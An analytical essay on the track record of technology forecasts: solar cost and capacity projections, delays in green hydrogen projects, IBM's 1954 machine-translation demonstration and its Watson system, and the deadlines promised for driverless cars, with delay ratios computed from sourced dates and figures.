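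Estimates of how much solar capacity was added in 2025 vary. IRENA counts 510 GW, while Casey (2026), in *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*, reports 664 GW, and the IEA's own photovoltaic programme counts about 690 GW, according to *Global solar additions hit 690 GW in 2025* (2026). The two higher counts already exceed the peak in the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario, which was 657 GW a year in 2040. In November 2026 the IEA forecast another 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031, as Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. That averages 600 GW a year over six years, which would be modest growth from IRENA's count for 2025 but a decline from the other two. The agency may be right this time, because no market grows exponentially forever, but it has expected the growth to stop many times before.

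Forecasters also badly underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections for the cost of solar installations between 2010 and 2020. Nine research teams had produced them with integrated assessment models, the models of economy, energy and climate that inform the UN's climate panel. On average, they projected a fall of 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

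An installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and $54 at 6%. It actually cost $20. The average may be a little unfair to the modellers, since some of the 2,905 scenarios presumably assumed weak climate policy and therefore little solar building. The 6% ceiling is harder to excuse because it covers the most favourable scenarios too.

### The learning curve

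The modellers knew that solar was getting cheaper, and many of them had a formula for it. The learning curve, also called Wright's law, says that the cost of a product falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles. If $C_0$ is the cost when producers have made $X_0$ units in total, the cost after $X$ units is

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-b}, \qquad \text{learning rate} = 1 - 2^{-b}$$

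*Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives a learning rate for silicon solar modules of 25% over forty years, which makes $b$ about 0.415. If a module costs $100 when the world has made 100 GW of them, it will cost $75 at 200 GW, $56 at 400 GW and $42 at 800 GW. Each step takes twice as much production as the one before, so costs keep falling at a steady yearly rate only if production keeps growing. If the world made 100 GW every year, the first doubling would take one year, the second two and the third four.

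The IEA's scenario has installed capacity, used here as a stand-in for cumulative production, growing 3.5-fold between 2015 and 2025, or 1.8 doublings. At a 25% learning rate, the cost of a module then falls by 40%. Actual capacity grew 10.7-fold, or 3.4 doublings, which gives a fall of 63%. So a forecaster with exactly the right learning rate could still have greatly overestimated the cost of solar by underestimating how much of it people would build. The learning rate matters too. For 2006 to 2020 alone it was 32%, which gives a fall of 73% with actual capacity growth.

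The two errors reinforce each other, because cheaper panels sell better and higher sales make panels cheaper. A model that doesn't limit this feedback can produce impossibly fast growth, so modellers cap how quickly solar can expand and set a floor on its cost. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for cost floors, and they point out that the constraints always push projections towards expensive and scarce renewables.

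Way and colleagues' own method is a learning curve with error bars and no minimum cost. Earlier researchers had tested it on 50 technologies by making roughly 6,000 forecasts from past dates, up to twenty years ahead, using only the data available at the time. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. Way and colleagues then tried it on solar, wind and batteries, and most of the later costs fell inside its 95% ranges.

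This is better evidence than most forecasting methods can offer, but in the energy tests Way and colleagues used the amount of each technology that people actually built. Somebody forecasting solar costs in 2010 would have had to guess that amount, which the IEA got badly wrong. Way and colleagues do cite one real forecast, made in 2010 with a simple learning curve, that came far closer to solar's 2020 cost than any IEA or integrated-assessment projection of the time. A learning curve also doesn't guarantee progress. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted cost of the vast majority of technologies has stayed roughly constant, so a forecaster has to measure a learning rate before relying on it.

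Mullins's collection of long-range forecasts gave only a muddled comparison between trends and experts, because each method came from only a few documents. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both methods on the same six technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took forecasts of 2019 costs from structured surveys of specialists, generated rival forecasts from past data with four simple models, and checked both against the actual costs. The models assumed that costs fall either with cumulative production or by a fixed share each year. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the technologies as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, the machine that splits water to make hydrogen.

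The models, which extended past cost trends, forecast costs more accurately than the experts did, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their median forecasts were closer to it for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six.

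Meng and colleagues rightly warn against generalising. They had only six technologies, all in one sector, over at most ten years in which new climate policies were changing the whole market, so their evidence is closer to one or two observations than to six. But the experts' overconfidence does appear elsewhere. Berkeley Lab surveyed wind specialists in 2015, and within about five years costs had fallen below even the specialists' low estimates, which they had given a 10% chance.

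### Green hydrogen projects and their dates

Most of these solar forecasters did not sell solar panels. Green hydrogen developers, however, make forecasts about their own projects, since they usually announce a planned plant's capacity and opening year. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025) tracked 190 projects that developers had announced for 2023. They compared three yearly editions of the IEA's project database, then researched which plants had opened.

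By 2021, developers had announced 4.3 GW of new capacity for 2023. That total fell to 2.6 GW in the 2022 edition and 1.0 GW in the 2023 edition. Developers opened 0.3 GW in 2023, 7% of the capacity announced by 2021. The equivalent share for 2022 was 6%.

The 7% overstates how well developers kept to their schedules, because it divides the capacity that opened in 2023 by the capacity on the 2021 list, whether or not these were the same projects. When Odenweller and Ueckerdt traced the projects on the 2021 list, they found that virtually none had opened on time. By capacity, 86% was late and 14% had disappeared from the database, which usually suggests cancellation but can have other causes. Of the capacity on the 2022 list, 3% opened on time. Most of the 0.3 GW must therefore have come from projects that joined the 2023 schedule later, either because they were new or because they had already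 missed an earlier date. The paper also gives 0.92 GW out of an expected 7.1 GW, or 13%, but those totals include plants that opened before 2023.

This test is stricter than the 30% rule that Mullins used. Under that rule, a plant announced two years ahead could open about seven months late and still count as a success, whereas Odenweller and Ueckerdt count any plant that missed the calendar year as delayed. Their 7% therefore isn't directly comparable to Mullins's 36%. They also didn't measure how late the plants were, so the delayed projects are open predictions with delay ratios above 1 by an unknown amount.

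Opening dates became only slightly more credible once the developer had committed money. None of the projects without a final investment decision in 2021 or 2022 opened on time in 2023. Where the developer had taken that decision by 2022, or had started building, 8% of the capacity opened on time.

Bad luck explains some of this. Odenweller and Ueckerdt mention the pandemic's disruption of supply chains, Europe's energy crisis and rising interest rates, and say it will take more years to learn whether 2022 and 2023 were exceptional. They also give reasons that have little to do with luck, namely that electrolysers became more expensive, few customers signed contracts to buy the hydrogen, and governments were slow to pay subsidies and settle the rules. And they suspect that some companies announce projects for strategic reasons, such as attracting attention or subsidies. Those projects would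 resemble vaporware, but we can't tell from a list of missed dates which developers believed their own schedules.

Although developers had missed earlier dates, the capacity they announced for 2030 rose from 161 GW to 422 GW over the same three editions of the database, and 97% of it was still at the concept or feasibility stage. Even GH2 (2025), an organisation that promotes green hydrogen, complained that many projects "remain stuck between ambition and implementation".

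Forecasters were at first too pessimistic about the cost of hydrogen equipment. Two of the six technologies that Meng and colleagues studied were electrolysers, and the forecasts were too high for five of the six, so at least one type of electrolyser must have been cheaper in 2019 than both experts and models expected. Electrolyser costs then rose. *Water electrolysis* describes an older survey in which 22 people from industry and academia expected the cost of one type to fall from $1,900 per kilowatt in 2015 to $900 in 2030, which can't be checked yet. A single discount for a whole technology is hard to justify when forecasters could be too pessimistic about hydrogen costs while developers were too optimistic about dates.

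### Why the errors went in opposite directions

Pessimistic solar forecasts and optimistic hydrogen announcements differ both in the technology and in who is making the prediction. If we had only these two cases, we could conclude that promoters forecast too high and outsiders too low.

The IEA, an outside forecaster, was far too low on solar power and a third too high on nuclear in the same 2010 outlook. It had solar reaching about 85 GW in 2017 and nuclear reaching 470 GW. According to DW, the actual figures were 402 GW and 353 GW. Outsiders had overestimated nuclear before. University of Reading's *Nuclear expansion failure shows simulations require change* (2023) describes an influential 1980s model that predicted widespread adoption of nuclear power.

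The IEA's critics attribute both errors to the governments overseeing the agency, which they say favoured nuclear and fossil fuels. Sven Teske, a researcher in Sydney, told DW he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in IEA scenarios was "basically dictated". This is hearsay, and even if it's true it can't be the whole explanation, because the nine modelling teams made the same mistake about solar.

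Perhaps the difference between solar and green hydrogen is demand. A solar farm feeds a grid that already has customers, but a steelmaker has to rebuild its plant before it can use green hydrogen, which Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate was more than seven times as expensive as natural gas in 2024. They calculate that without a carbon price, the projects announced for 2030 would need $1.3 trillion in subsidies, about four times what governments had announced. This surely helps explain hydrogen's delays. But nuclear plants feed the same grids as solar farms, and forecasters still expected too many of them. Solar also had large subsidies for years. So an existing market clearly isn't enough to beat a forecast, though it may be necessary.

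A more popular explanation is unit size. Factories make millions of nearly identical solar panels and can correct a mistake in the next batch. A nuclear plant is a huge project that builders adapt to each site, and years may pass before they can apply what they learned. Odenweller and Ueckerdt cite research in which large projects almost always ran late and over budget, and complex technologies such as carbon capture failed about as often as hydrogen, while solar and wind did not. Nuclear fits this pattern well but is a poor test of the explanation, because its delays and rising costs were well known long before anyone used unit size to explain them.

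Hydrogen is a better test, and here the explanation seems at least partly fitted to the results afterwards. Factories can mass-produce an electrolyser's core, the stack, but engineers largely have to design the surrounding plant for each site. Before the results for 2022 and 2023 were in, it was reasonable to class electrolysers with solar panels. In 2022, Way and colleagues grouped them with solar, wind and batteries as technologies with strong progress trends, though they warned that the electrolyser data were short and volatile. Odenweller and Ueckerdt, writing after the delays, stressed the bespoke parts but also called the classification unsettled. It matters a great deal for forecasts. *The structure of technological learning* finds that different, equally defensible ways of modelling the stack, the surrounding plant and the construction work lead to materially different cost projections,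 even with the same learning rate.

In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) tried to make the idea testable. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, then converted the ratings into a range of learning rates. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected costs overlapped with 83–100% of the actual ones. This is encouraging, but the experts already knew that solar had become cheap when they gave their ratings, and a wide enough range will overlap with almost anything. A fair test would need ratings made before the outcome was known.

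Distinguishing measured trends from plans works best, partly because it takes less judgement. Solar capacity had been growing exponentially, and the IEA expected the growth to stop. Nuclear capacity had levelled off, and both the IEA and the International Atomic Energy Agency expected growth to resume. Even the latter's low projection in 2011 had capacity rising from 367 GW to 501 GW, according to Nuclear News. Extending the solar and nuclear trends would have been more accurate than the official outlooks. Extending the trend would also have worked better for nuclear costs, which had been rising. The 60 specialists surveyed in *Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy* expected the designs of the day to be somewhat more expensive in 2030 than in 2010, so people who knew the field well didn't necessarily oversell it.

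Green hydrogen had no comparable trend in completed plants. The list of announced projects grew steeply, but extrapolating it meant extrapolating intentions. A forecaster in 2021 could have seen this without knowing how the projects would turn out, though it is less certain that the same is true of unit size. Three technologies are a very small sample, and a trend can break, as it did when electrolyser costs rose. But a vendor's date for something nobody has yet built at scale deserves a much larger discount than a claim that continues a series of measurements. Where such a series exists, the caution of outside experts isn't a safe baseline, because in solar's case they were too cautious.

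## Two IBM demonstrations: translation in 1954 and Watson in 2011

When IBM showed a computer translating Russian in January 1954, forecasters had no earlier measurements to extrapolate from. Previous research on machine translation had been theory or trials with punched cards, so the audience had to judge the technology from a single demonstration. IBM gave a much fairer demonstration in 2011, when its Watson computer beat two champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Both machines did what they appeared to do, but the expectations that followed were far too high.

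### Six rules and 250 words

IBM built the 1954 system with Georgetown University, where Leon Dostert ran the language institute. The linguist Paul Garvin worked out the translation rules and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. At IBM's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and within seconds the machine printed English translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), reports more than sixty sentences in total.

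The computer stored 250 Russian words, stems and endings. Each had one or two English equivalents and some code numbers, which determined which of six rules applied. One rule chose between two meanings by checking the preceding word. For example, the Russian *o* can mean "about" or "of". Its code, 141, made the program check the preceding word for the code 241, which selected "about", or 242, which selected "of". *Nauka* ("science") had the code 242, so the program translated *nauka o* as "science of".

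Many of the codes had little to do with grammar. The historian John Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reconstructed the system largely from Garvin's later account. The same rule also handled *yavlyayetsya*, which it had to translate as "appears" in one sentence and "constitutes" in three others. Garvin gave the name Vladimir the code 241, which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". He gave 242 to the words for "law", "understanding" and "compounds", which happened to precede the verb in the other three. The rule checked only the neighbouring word, so it used the code for "compounds" although the subject of that sentence was the *science* of oxygen compounds. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery".

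If a visitor had asked for a translation of the Russian sentence meaning "Vladimir constitutes an important factor", Garvin's codes would have produced "appears" for the verb, even though all the sentence's words were used in the demonstration.

The dictionary contained only the words needed for the chosen sentences. The sentences included no negatives or questions, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so a translator has to decide where English needs "the" or "a". Garvin mostly avoided this problem by choosing sentences that needed few articles in English.

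Members of the Georgetown group later denied that the demonstration was a deception, since the program ran and produced the translations from its rules. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, accepts this defence only for the chemistry sentences, which made up most of the total. These sentences followed a few patterns, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal", and the program could have translated others like them with more words in its dictionary. For the remaining sentences, Garvin had written dictionary entries specially for the demonstration. Journalists found these sentences more interesting, and all three translations quoted in IBM's press release came from this group.

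IBM was open about how small the system was. The press release gave the number of words and rules, and Dostert compared the event to Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers first flew. He also said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But the audience couldn't see how closely the rules fitted the sentences. The operator knew no Russian, which impressed reporters and ruled out a secret translator at the keyboard, but Garvin had already done the difficult part of the translating when he wrote the dictionary.

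### Dostert's forecast and the ALPAC report

Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told the *New York Times* that a machine designed for translation should be ready in three to five years, as Plumb (1954) reported. Ubell (1954) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that Dostert also gave three to five years for machines that could read printed text. These were different engineering problems, so the shared estimate was probably more a hopeful guess than a calculation. Dostert also estimated that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules.

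He wanted the demonstration to attract research money, and it eventually did, indirectly. Soviet researchers read about it and began work on their own system. In June 1956 Georgetown received a grant, officially from the National Science Foundation but actually from the Central Intelligence Agency, and Soviet interest seemed at the time to have prompted it. The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

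By 1964 the government agencies paying for this research were worried about the lack of progress and appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee. Its report, ALPAC (1966), printed four systems' recent translations of a Russian article on space biology. The one based on Georgetown's work left many words in Russian and translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". The committee then printed eleven sentences from the 1954 system, which were much easier to read, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

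The committee also reported that people reading unedited machine translations in physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing improved the text but eliminated the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 for human translators on contract. ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

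Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison with 1954 unfair, because the later systems had to handle unprepared text and the earlier one had been built for the sentences it translated. He's right, but the unfair comparison is also part of the damage a tailored demonstration can do, because it made researchers attempting the real task look as if they had gone backwards.

According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. It wasn't the only cause, since Georgetown had received nothing after 1963. A few other projects continued, but Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found that only a small number of American institutions still had them. ALPAC put government spending over the previous decade at about $20 million, though Hutchins thinks spending on American translation research was nearer $12–13 million.

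### How late was machine translation?

The delay ratio depends on what counts as fulfilling Dostert's forecast. The dates below come from *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014), *Online and Free! Ten Years of Online Machine Translation* (Gaspari and Hutchins, 2007), and *Breaking down the language barrier* (Google, 2012).

| Event | Date | Wait since January 1954 | Ratio to five years | Ratio to three years |
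|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force installs the Systran system | 1970 | 16 years | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| European Commission installs Systran, and Canada's Météo translates weather reports | 1976 | 22 years | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| Babel Fish offers free translation to any internet user | December 1997 | 43.9 years | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| Google Translate has over 200 million monthly users | April 2012 | 58.3 years | 11.7 | 19.4 |

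Mass use is best dated from Babel Fish, which was handling 500,000 translations a day by May 1998. That gives a delay ratio of about 9 if Dostert meant five years and about 15 if he meant three. Over half of the requests were only one or two words long, so many people were using it as a dictionary. Readers who consider this too trivial to count can use Google's later figure, which gives a higher ratio. More than a billion people a month were asking Google for translations by April 2026, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026).

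Dostert spoke of important areas of several languages, not mass use, so 1976 is a fairer date for his claim and gives a ratio between 4.4 and 7.3. A very generous scorer might accept the system that IBM had running for the Air Force in 1959, five years after the demonstration, but it handled only Russian and the Air Force needed people to edit the output.

The sceptics' record is also mixed. The Air Force installed Systran only four years after ALPAC reported no predictable prospect of useful machine translation. The committee had defined machine translation as needing no human editing, so it could call the technology a failure even where people were using it. Hutchins notes that many readers who mainly wanted information quickly were satisfied with the crude output of the 1960s.

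### Why *Jeopardy!* suited Watson

In February 2011 Watson won a televised two-game match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. The clues came from games that the show's writers had prepared for human contestants. IBM did not choose them, and Watson's programmers had not seen them. The match was far stronger evidence of ability than the 1954 demonstration.

The quiz was still an unusually convenient task for a computer. Its answers are short and usually names, and IBM's researchers found that about 95% were Wikipedia article titles. Watson could therefore search a large store of text for candidate answers, score the evidence for each, and choose the best. The show also had a large archive of old clues with agreed answers, so the researchers could measure whether each change to the software helped.

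Jeopardy! contestants can stay silent when they are unsure, which suits a system that estimates its own confidence. Watson received the clues as text, the organisers left out clues that used pictures or sound, and a computer can press a buzzer very quickly and consistently. In the final round of the first game, where everyone has to answer, Watson answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". Its confidence was so low that it would not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue.

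Choosing a cancer treatment has few of these advantages. The relevant facts may be scattered through a patient's notes, specialists can reasonably disagree about the best option, and it may take years to learn whether a choice was right. Doctors also can't skip hard cases the way a quiz contestant can skip hard questions.

### Watson in cancer care

Within days of the match, IBM and Nuance, a speech-recognition company, said they expected to sell their first health products based on Watson in 18 to 24 months. IBM announced commercial products in February 2013, though with different partners, the insurer WellPoint and the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer hospital in New York. The delay ratio for the release date is therefore about 1. The larger promise was that Watson would absorb the medical literature, interpret patients' records and bring the expertise of a leading cancer centre to doctors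 everywhere.

One of the first big attempts was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which began working with IBM in 2012 on a system to advise on leukaemia treatment. Auditors from the University of Texas System later found that the hospital had paid outside firms $62.1 million for the project. IBM received $39.2 million of that, under a contract that had started at $2.4 million. The hospital had tested the system but never put it into routine use, and it didn't work with the hospital's new electronic records. The auditors examined spending and management and expressly gave no opinion on the science. IBM replied that the research had succeeded, that the system's recommendations had agreed with experts about 90% of the time, and that MD Anderson could probably have deployed it if the work had continued.

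IBM's main product, Watson for Oncology, was a separate system that it trained with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Several hospitals compared its suggestions with their own doctors' decisions:

- In Bangalore, India, Watson agreed with a panel of doctors on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases.
- A South Korean hospital found agreement on about 49% of 656 colon cancer cases.
- A Chinese study found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer.

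These percentages aren't directly comparable. The Indian study counted any treatment that Watson marked "recommended" or "for consideration", while the Korean figure covers only the first group. The Indian panel also reviewed only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, to allow for newer treatments, so the review could raise the score but not lower it. The low figure for stomach cancer partly reflects drugs that are standard in China but uncommon in the United States. None of these studies measured whether patients did better, so neither that figure nor the 93% shows whether Watson's advice was good medicine. High agreement also doesn't show that Watson was useful, since a system that always agreed with the doctors would add little except reassurance.

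In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents from the previous year that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. In one example, Watson suggested a drug for a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding, despite the drug's warning against such use. According to the documents, Watson's training had relied on the treatment preferences of a few specialists and a small number of invented cases, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the bleeding patient was part of a test and not a real person. IBM said that it had improved the product in response to feedback and new evidence, and that 230 hospitals were using it. STAT did not report that Watson had harmed any patient.

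In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health companies. It said it was selling to focus on cloud computing and AI for business. The sale price is a poor measure of the cancer product's success, since most of what IBM sold came from the companies it had bought, but it shows how far the health business had fallen short of IBM's plans.

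### Questions to ask of a demonstration

A successful demonstration proves that a system can do the task at least once under the conditions shown, which can be valuable to know. Nobody had run a translation program on a commercial computer before 1954, and Hutchins finds it remarkable that IBM and Georgetown managed it at all with the machines of the time. But people usually want to know how a system will do in deployment, when people who did not build it use it regularly.

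The easiest way to check a demonstration is to ask who chose the inputs and then try a different one. At a 1961 conference in Teddington, England, a company founded by Ariadne Lukjanow, formerly of Georgetown, showed excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda*. The demonstrators refused every request to try other Russian texts, and Hutchins concludes that they had clearly deceived their audience. On *Jeopardy!*, IBM did not choose the clues Watson had to answer.

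It also matters how many attempts the maker made, a question that applies equally to Tesla's 2016 driving video. Suppose a good system succeeds nine times in ten and a poor one succeeds once in ten. If the maker announces a single attempt in advance and it works, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is strong evidence for the good system. Now suppose the maker records twenty attempts and shows only the best. A good system will almost certainly produce a success, but so will a poor one with probability

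$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.14, so viewers learn almost nothing about which system they are watching. IBM couldn't select Watson's best performance in this way, because it had agreed to the televised match beforehand. IBM also reported that Watson had won 71% of 55 practice games against former champions, which is better evidence of its reliability than the televised victory.

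Human help is harder to see, especially when people gave it in advance. Some help is needed only once, such as writing a program that then works on new material. Garvin's help was more of a limitation, because a sentence on a new subject could require more special entries. Watson for Oncology similarly needed specialists to prepare cases for each type of cancer and to revise its advice as treatments changed. It is therefore useful to ask how much extra human work the next hundred cases will need.

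Finally, forecasters should ask how ordinary use differs from the demonstration. At MD Anderson the records system changed, and in China doctors preferred different drugs. Similar changes can make AI systems' everyday performance differ from labs' recent test scores. What people would otherwise use also matters. ALPAC compared machine translation unfavorably with human translators, who were available and cheaper. Thirty years later, many people who used Babel Fish would otherwise have had no translation, and a poor one was often good enough for them.

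## Driverless cars: company dates against the record

In October 2016 Tesla posted a video of one of its cars driving through Californian suburbs to the company's offices and parking itself. A man sat behind the wheel without touching it, and the opening caption said he was "only there for legal reasons". That week Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving, and it began charging for software that did not yet exist.

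Ashok Elluswamy, an engineer who had worked on the video and later ran Tesla's Autopilot software, described under oath in 2022 how the company made it. Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, which it did not do for its customers' cars. Drivers had to take over during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. He testified that Tesla had wanted to show what it could build, not what customers could buy. The company therefore chose the route, prepared the car for it and picked the take, which makes the video more like IBM's 1954 translations than Watson's quiz match. A much better guide was available within months of the video, when Tesla told California's regulators that people had taken over from its test cars 182 times in 550 miles in 2016, about once every three miles.

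### Eight dated promises

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, went further than the video and gave dates. So did most of his competitors, including Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise, a start-up that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016. John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made his predictions in an essay. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists the Tesla and Lyft promises below among 44 failed predictions. Where a company named only a year, the delay ratio assumes the last day of that year, which favours the company. The ratio is a lower bound for promises that were abandoned or still unmet in December 2026.

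| Company and date | Promise | Due | What happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" car in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | at least 1.9 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars to provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | September 2021 | People still drive most Lyft cars | at least 2.0 |
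| Lyft, September 2016 | Private car ownership to "all-but end in major U.S. cities" | 2025 | It has not | at least 1.1 |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | 2017 | Tesla missed the date by years | at least 7 |
| GM and Cruise, November 2017 | A large commercial driverless service in dense cities | 2019 | Cruise sold driverless rides in part of San Francisco from June 2022 | 2.2 |
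| Waymo, March 2018 | A self-driving taxi service for the public | 2018 | December 2018 with a person at the wheel, October 2020 without | 0.9 or 3.3 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | "Up to 20,000" Jaguars, serving "a potential one million trips per day" | 2022 | About 4,000 vehicles and over 500,000 trips a week in November 2026 | at least 1.8 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 | at least 4.5 |

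Only one of the eight promises, Waymo's, was met on time, and only if we allow a person at the wheel. If we use a ratio of 3.3 for that promise, the median across all eight is at least 2.1. We can give only a lower bound because six of the eight promises are either still pending or abandoned.

The ratios also don't show how far short some companies fell. Tesla has about 0.13% of the million robotaxis Musk promised. Waymo has a fifth of its promised 20,000 vehicles and gives roughly 7% of its promised million daily trips, but it qualified those figures with "up to" and "potential", so they were not firm commitments. Mullins would have excluded the promise from her collection as too vague.

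These promises are famous, so they may well be less accurate than ordinary ones. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks reproduces a chart of twenty forecasts that car and technology executives had made by 2017. He reports that eighteen had fallen due and none of those had happened, even late. However, he shows the chart as a reminder of the hype, and he is strict about what counts as driverless. Keenable's list is even less useful for judging whether forecasts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. It has only two forecasts that were too pessimistic, but because it collects missed deadlines, it would leave out most events that arrived early.

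### What counts as a driverless car

Waymo's single promise has two ratios because the score depends heavily on how the promise is defined. In December 2015 Musk said Tesla would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years". The next table scores that forecast against four possible meanings, both for the first company to achieve each one and for Tesla alone.

| Event | Any company | Ratio | Tesla | Ratio |
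|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trip on public roads with nobody at the wheel | October 2015 | Already done | June 2025 | 4.8 |
| A paid service in one district | October 2020 | 2.4 | By July 2026 | at most 5.3 |
| A service in ten or more cities | By April 2026 | at most 5.2 | Not yet | at least 5.4 |
| Any car on any road | Not yet | at least 5.4 | Not yet | at least 5.4 |

Driverless cars, by the weakest definition, arrived two months before Musk spoke, when a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel. Waymo started a paid driverless service five years later, on the wide, dry streets of Phoenix's suburbs. It took more than five more years to reach ten cities. In an interview in Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026), Waymo said it was serving 11 cities in April.

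Musk was talking about cars that people could buy, so he clearly meant something near the bottom of the table. Tesla still calls the system in its passenger cars Full Self-Driving (Supervised). But a defender of the industry could use correct dates to pick the second row and say that experts in 2015 were off by a factor of 2.4, and a critic could just as accurately pick the last row and say the technology has never arrived.

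The expected product has also changed. Brooks points out that people once pictured a family car that would take its owner anywhere, but "self-driving car" now usually means a driverless taxi within a mapped area. This makes it easy to credit the companies with something they didn't promise.

### Why the last stretch took so long

Most driving is easy, and a system that handles the easy part looks impressive on video. The trouble comes from situations that are individually rare but collectively happen every day. Brooks describes one outside his house in San Francisco, where an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery lorry with a nine-foot load sticking out of it, and he stood in the road to stop it. A human driver would have understood what the lorry was doing and turned round.

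Some rare events also affect every car at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. Waymo had added the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was small. Years of ordinary driving would not have exposed the problem, because it occurred only when a large fleet was operating during a large power cut.

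Proving that a car is safe is slow for a different reason. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about one per 100 million miles, so even a dangerous system can go a long way without killing anyone. If $r$ is the human death rate per mile, a system exactly as dangerous as people would have a probability of $e^{-rn}$ of driving $n$ miles without a death. Setting that to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \text{ per 100 million miles}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

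Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published the figure of 275 million miles in 2016, in the middle of the boom in promises. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. The figure alone therefore made a deadline of 2019 or 2020 look very doubtful for a company that wanted statistical proof before launching. Waymo said in 2020 that its first 10 million miles on public roads had taken ten years and the next 10 million had taken one, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. At the second pace, Waymo would have needed another 25 years to reach 275 million.

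The companies launched without this evidence and collected it by carrying passengers. Waymo reports 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had in the same five areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. This is the company's own claim, and the human benchmark involves some judgement, but Waymo publishes its data and method, and injuries are common enough that the difference is not luck. The miles do not satisfy the RAND formula, which requires no deaths.

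Remote assistance made an earlier launch possible, because a car that can ask for help doesn't have to handle every situation on its own. Such help seems to be much rarer than people believe. Brooks wrote in January that people think it comes every few miles, but Hubbard (2026), using the state regulator's figures in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops between July and September, about 4 per 100 rides or one every 200 miles. The true rate of human help could be higher if remote workers also answer questions while a car keeps moving. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 to do things like close a door that a passenger left open.

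Cruise shows how badly a single accident can hurt a driverless car company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. GM halted the service and gave up on it in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Cruise might have survived the accident if it had been open about what happened.

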